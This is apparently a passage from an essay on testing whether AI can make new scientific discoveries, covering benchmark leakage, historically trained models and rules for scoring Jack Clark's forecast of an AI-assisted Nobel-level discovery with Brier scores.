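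This is a demanding target because Einstein developed general relativity from abstract principles, such as the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, rather than by fitting an equation to data on Mercury's orbit. He looked for a theory that satisfied those principles, and only afterwards for evidence. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new frameworks. They find many examples of AI making the first two kinds of discovery and none of it making the third.

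Today's ordinary models can't take the test on relativity because they were trained on text about it, and disguising the question may not help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a language model with 20 billion parameters on three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names but only 48 percent with disguised ones, which is no better than guessing. Disguising the names lowered its score on quasicrystals from 100 percent to 50, but its score on relativity stayed at 100 percent because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) gives the answer away even when the symbols are renamed. The model is small by current standards, so the result is better evidence about how answers leak than about what the best models can do.

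A cleaner approach is to train a new model only on old text. Shalyt and colleagues mention a recent attempt at the 1911 test, called Machina Mirabilis, without claiming that it succeeded. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model trained on historical text and cites another, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1930. Talkie could be tested on nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938, but not on relativity, which was published before its cutoff.

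The cutoff date matters a great deal because Einstein had already published the idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907. Training text up to 1911 may therefore include the most important clue, and text up to the end of 1913 could even include the draft theory that Einstein published that year with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Stopping in 1900 and asking for special relativity is a fairer test, although the people who choose the observations will still know which ones turned out to matter. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model learns from, and the model might be too weak to do physics.

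Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, since no book could contain the answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests how well models understand physics in invented worlds. Its procedure, which included two judges and a human audit of the results, was recorded before the tests. Shalyt and colleagues think that if AI could find simple theories in such worlds but not in ours, the obstacle might partly be physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complex or too hard to test.

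An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery without passing any version of this test. Einstein's Nobel Prize citation named his law of the photoelectric effect but not relativity.

### Making Clark's forecast scoreable

Clark's forecast of a Nobel-winning discovery does not specify the field, how much of the work the AI must do, or who decides whether a discovery qualifies before a prize is awarded. The date is also ambiguous, because his text places the discovery in April 2027, while the version in Asharq Al-Awsat allows any time up to about then.

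The difference is large. By Greenwald's count, the science prizes from 1991 to 2011 rewarded 77 contributions, or about 3.67 a year. If scientists make such discoveries at that rate and at random times, the chance of at least one in any given month is

1 − e^(−3.67/12) ≈ 0.26

The chance is about 97 percent for the eleven months from Clark's lecture to the end of April 2027. So if any use of AI counts and nearly every laboratory uses it, a forecast worded "by April" is almost certain to come true and one worded "in April" will probably fail, but neither outcome would be much evidence about AI.

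A better version would settle the open questions in advance. Here are three possible rules, all for discoveries that a team makes public between 20 May 2026 and 30 April 2027:

| | Prize rule | Panel rule | Early rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which discovery? | One that wins a Nobel in physics, chemistry or medicine | One in any science or mathematics that ranks with recent Nobel-winning work | One in a Nobel field that an outside team has confirmed |
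| What share by AI? | Any use that the team discloses | A decisive idea, shown in a dated log | Any use that the team discloses |
| Who judges? | The Nobel committees | Nine specialists with no stake in the result | Past laureates in the field, most of whom must expect it to win |
| By when? | End of 2060 | April 2032 | April 2028 |

The rules can disagree about the same event. The first event below is real and the other two are imaginary.

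| Event | Prize rule | Panel rule | Early rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | No, there is no mathematics prize | Probably yes, if the log is good enough | No |
| An AI notices a strange signal in old telescope data; physicists explain it in 2040 and win in 2050 | Yes | No, its importance wasn't clear by 2032 | No |
| Chemists think of a much better superconductor and an AI does the calculations; others soon confirm it, and it wins in 2035 | Yes | No, people had the idea | Yes |

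The panel rule is the most useful of the three for the debate about AI because it requires the AI to contribute something essential. It also depends most on opinion, and its judges could miss a discovery like the telescope signal. The prize rule is less open to dispute, but it takes decades to resolve and hardly tests the AI's contribution. A forecaster could reasonably give a separate probability for each rule.

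Those probabilities would make it possible to score the forecaster, for example with the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If a forecaster believes the chance is 60 percent, saying so gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Saying 90 percent gives 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, which is worse. King recommends rules with this property for judging how well an AI scientist knows its own uncertainty, and they work equally well for people who make forecasts about AI.

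A single score mostly reflects luck, so it would help to score Clark's other predictions from the same lecture too. He expects autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue to exist in November 2027, and two-legged robots to be doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028. Clark didn't give a probability for any of these. If he did, and defined "autonomous company", the first score could be available by the end of 2027.
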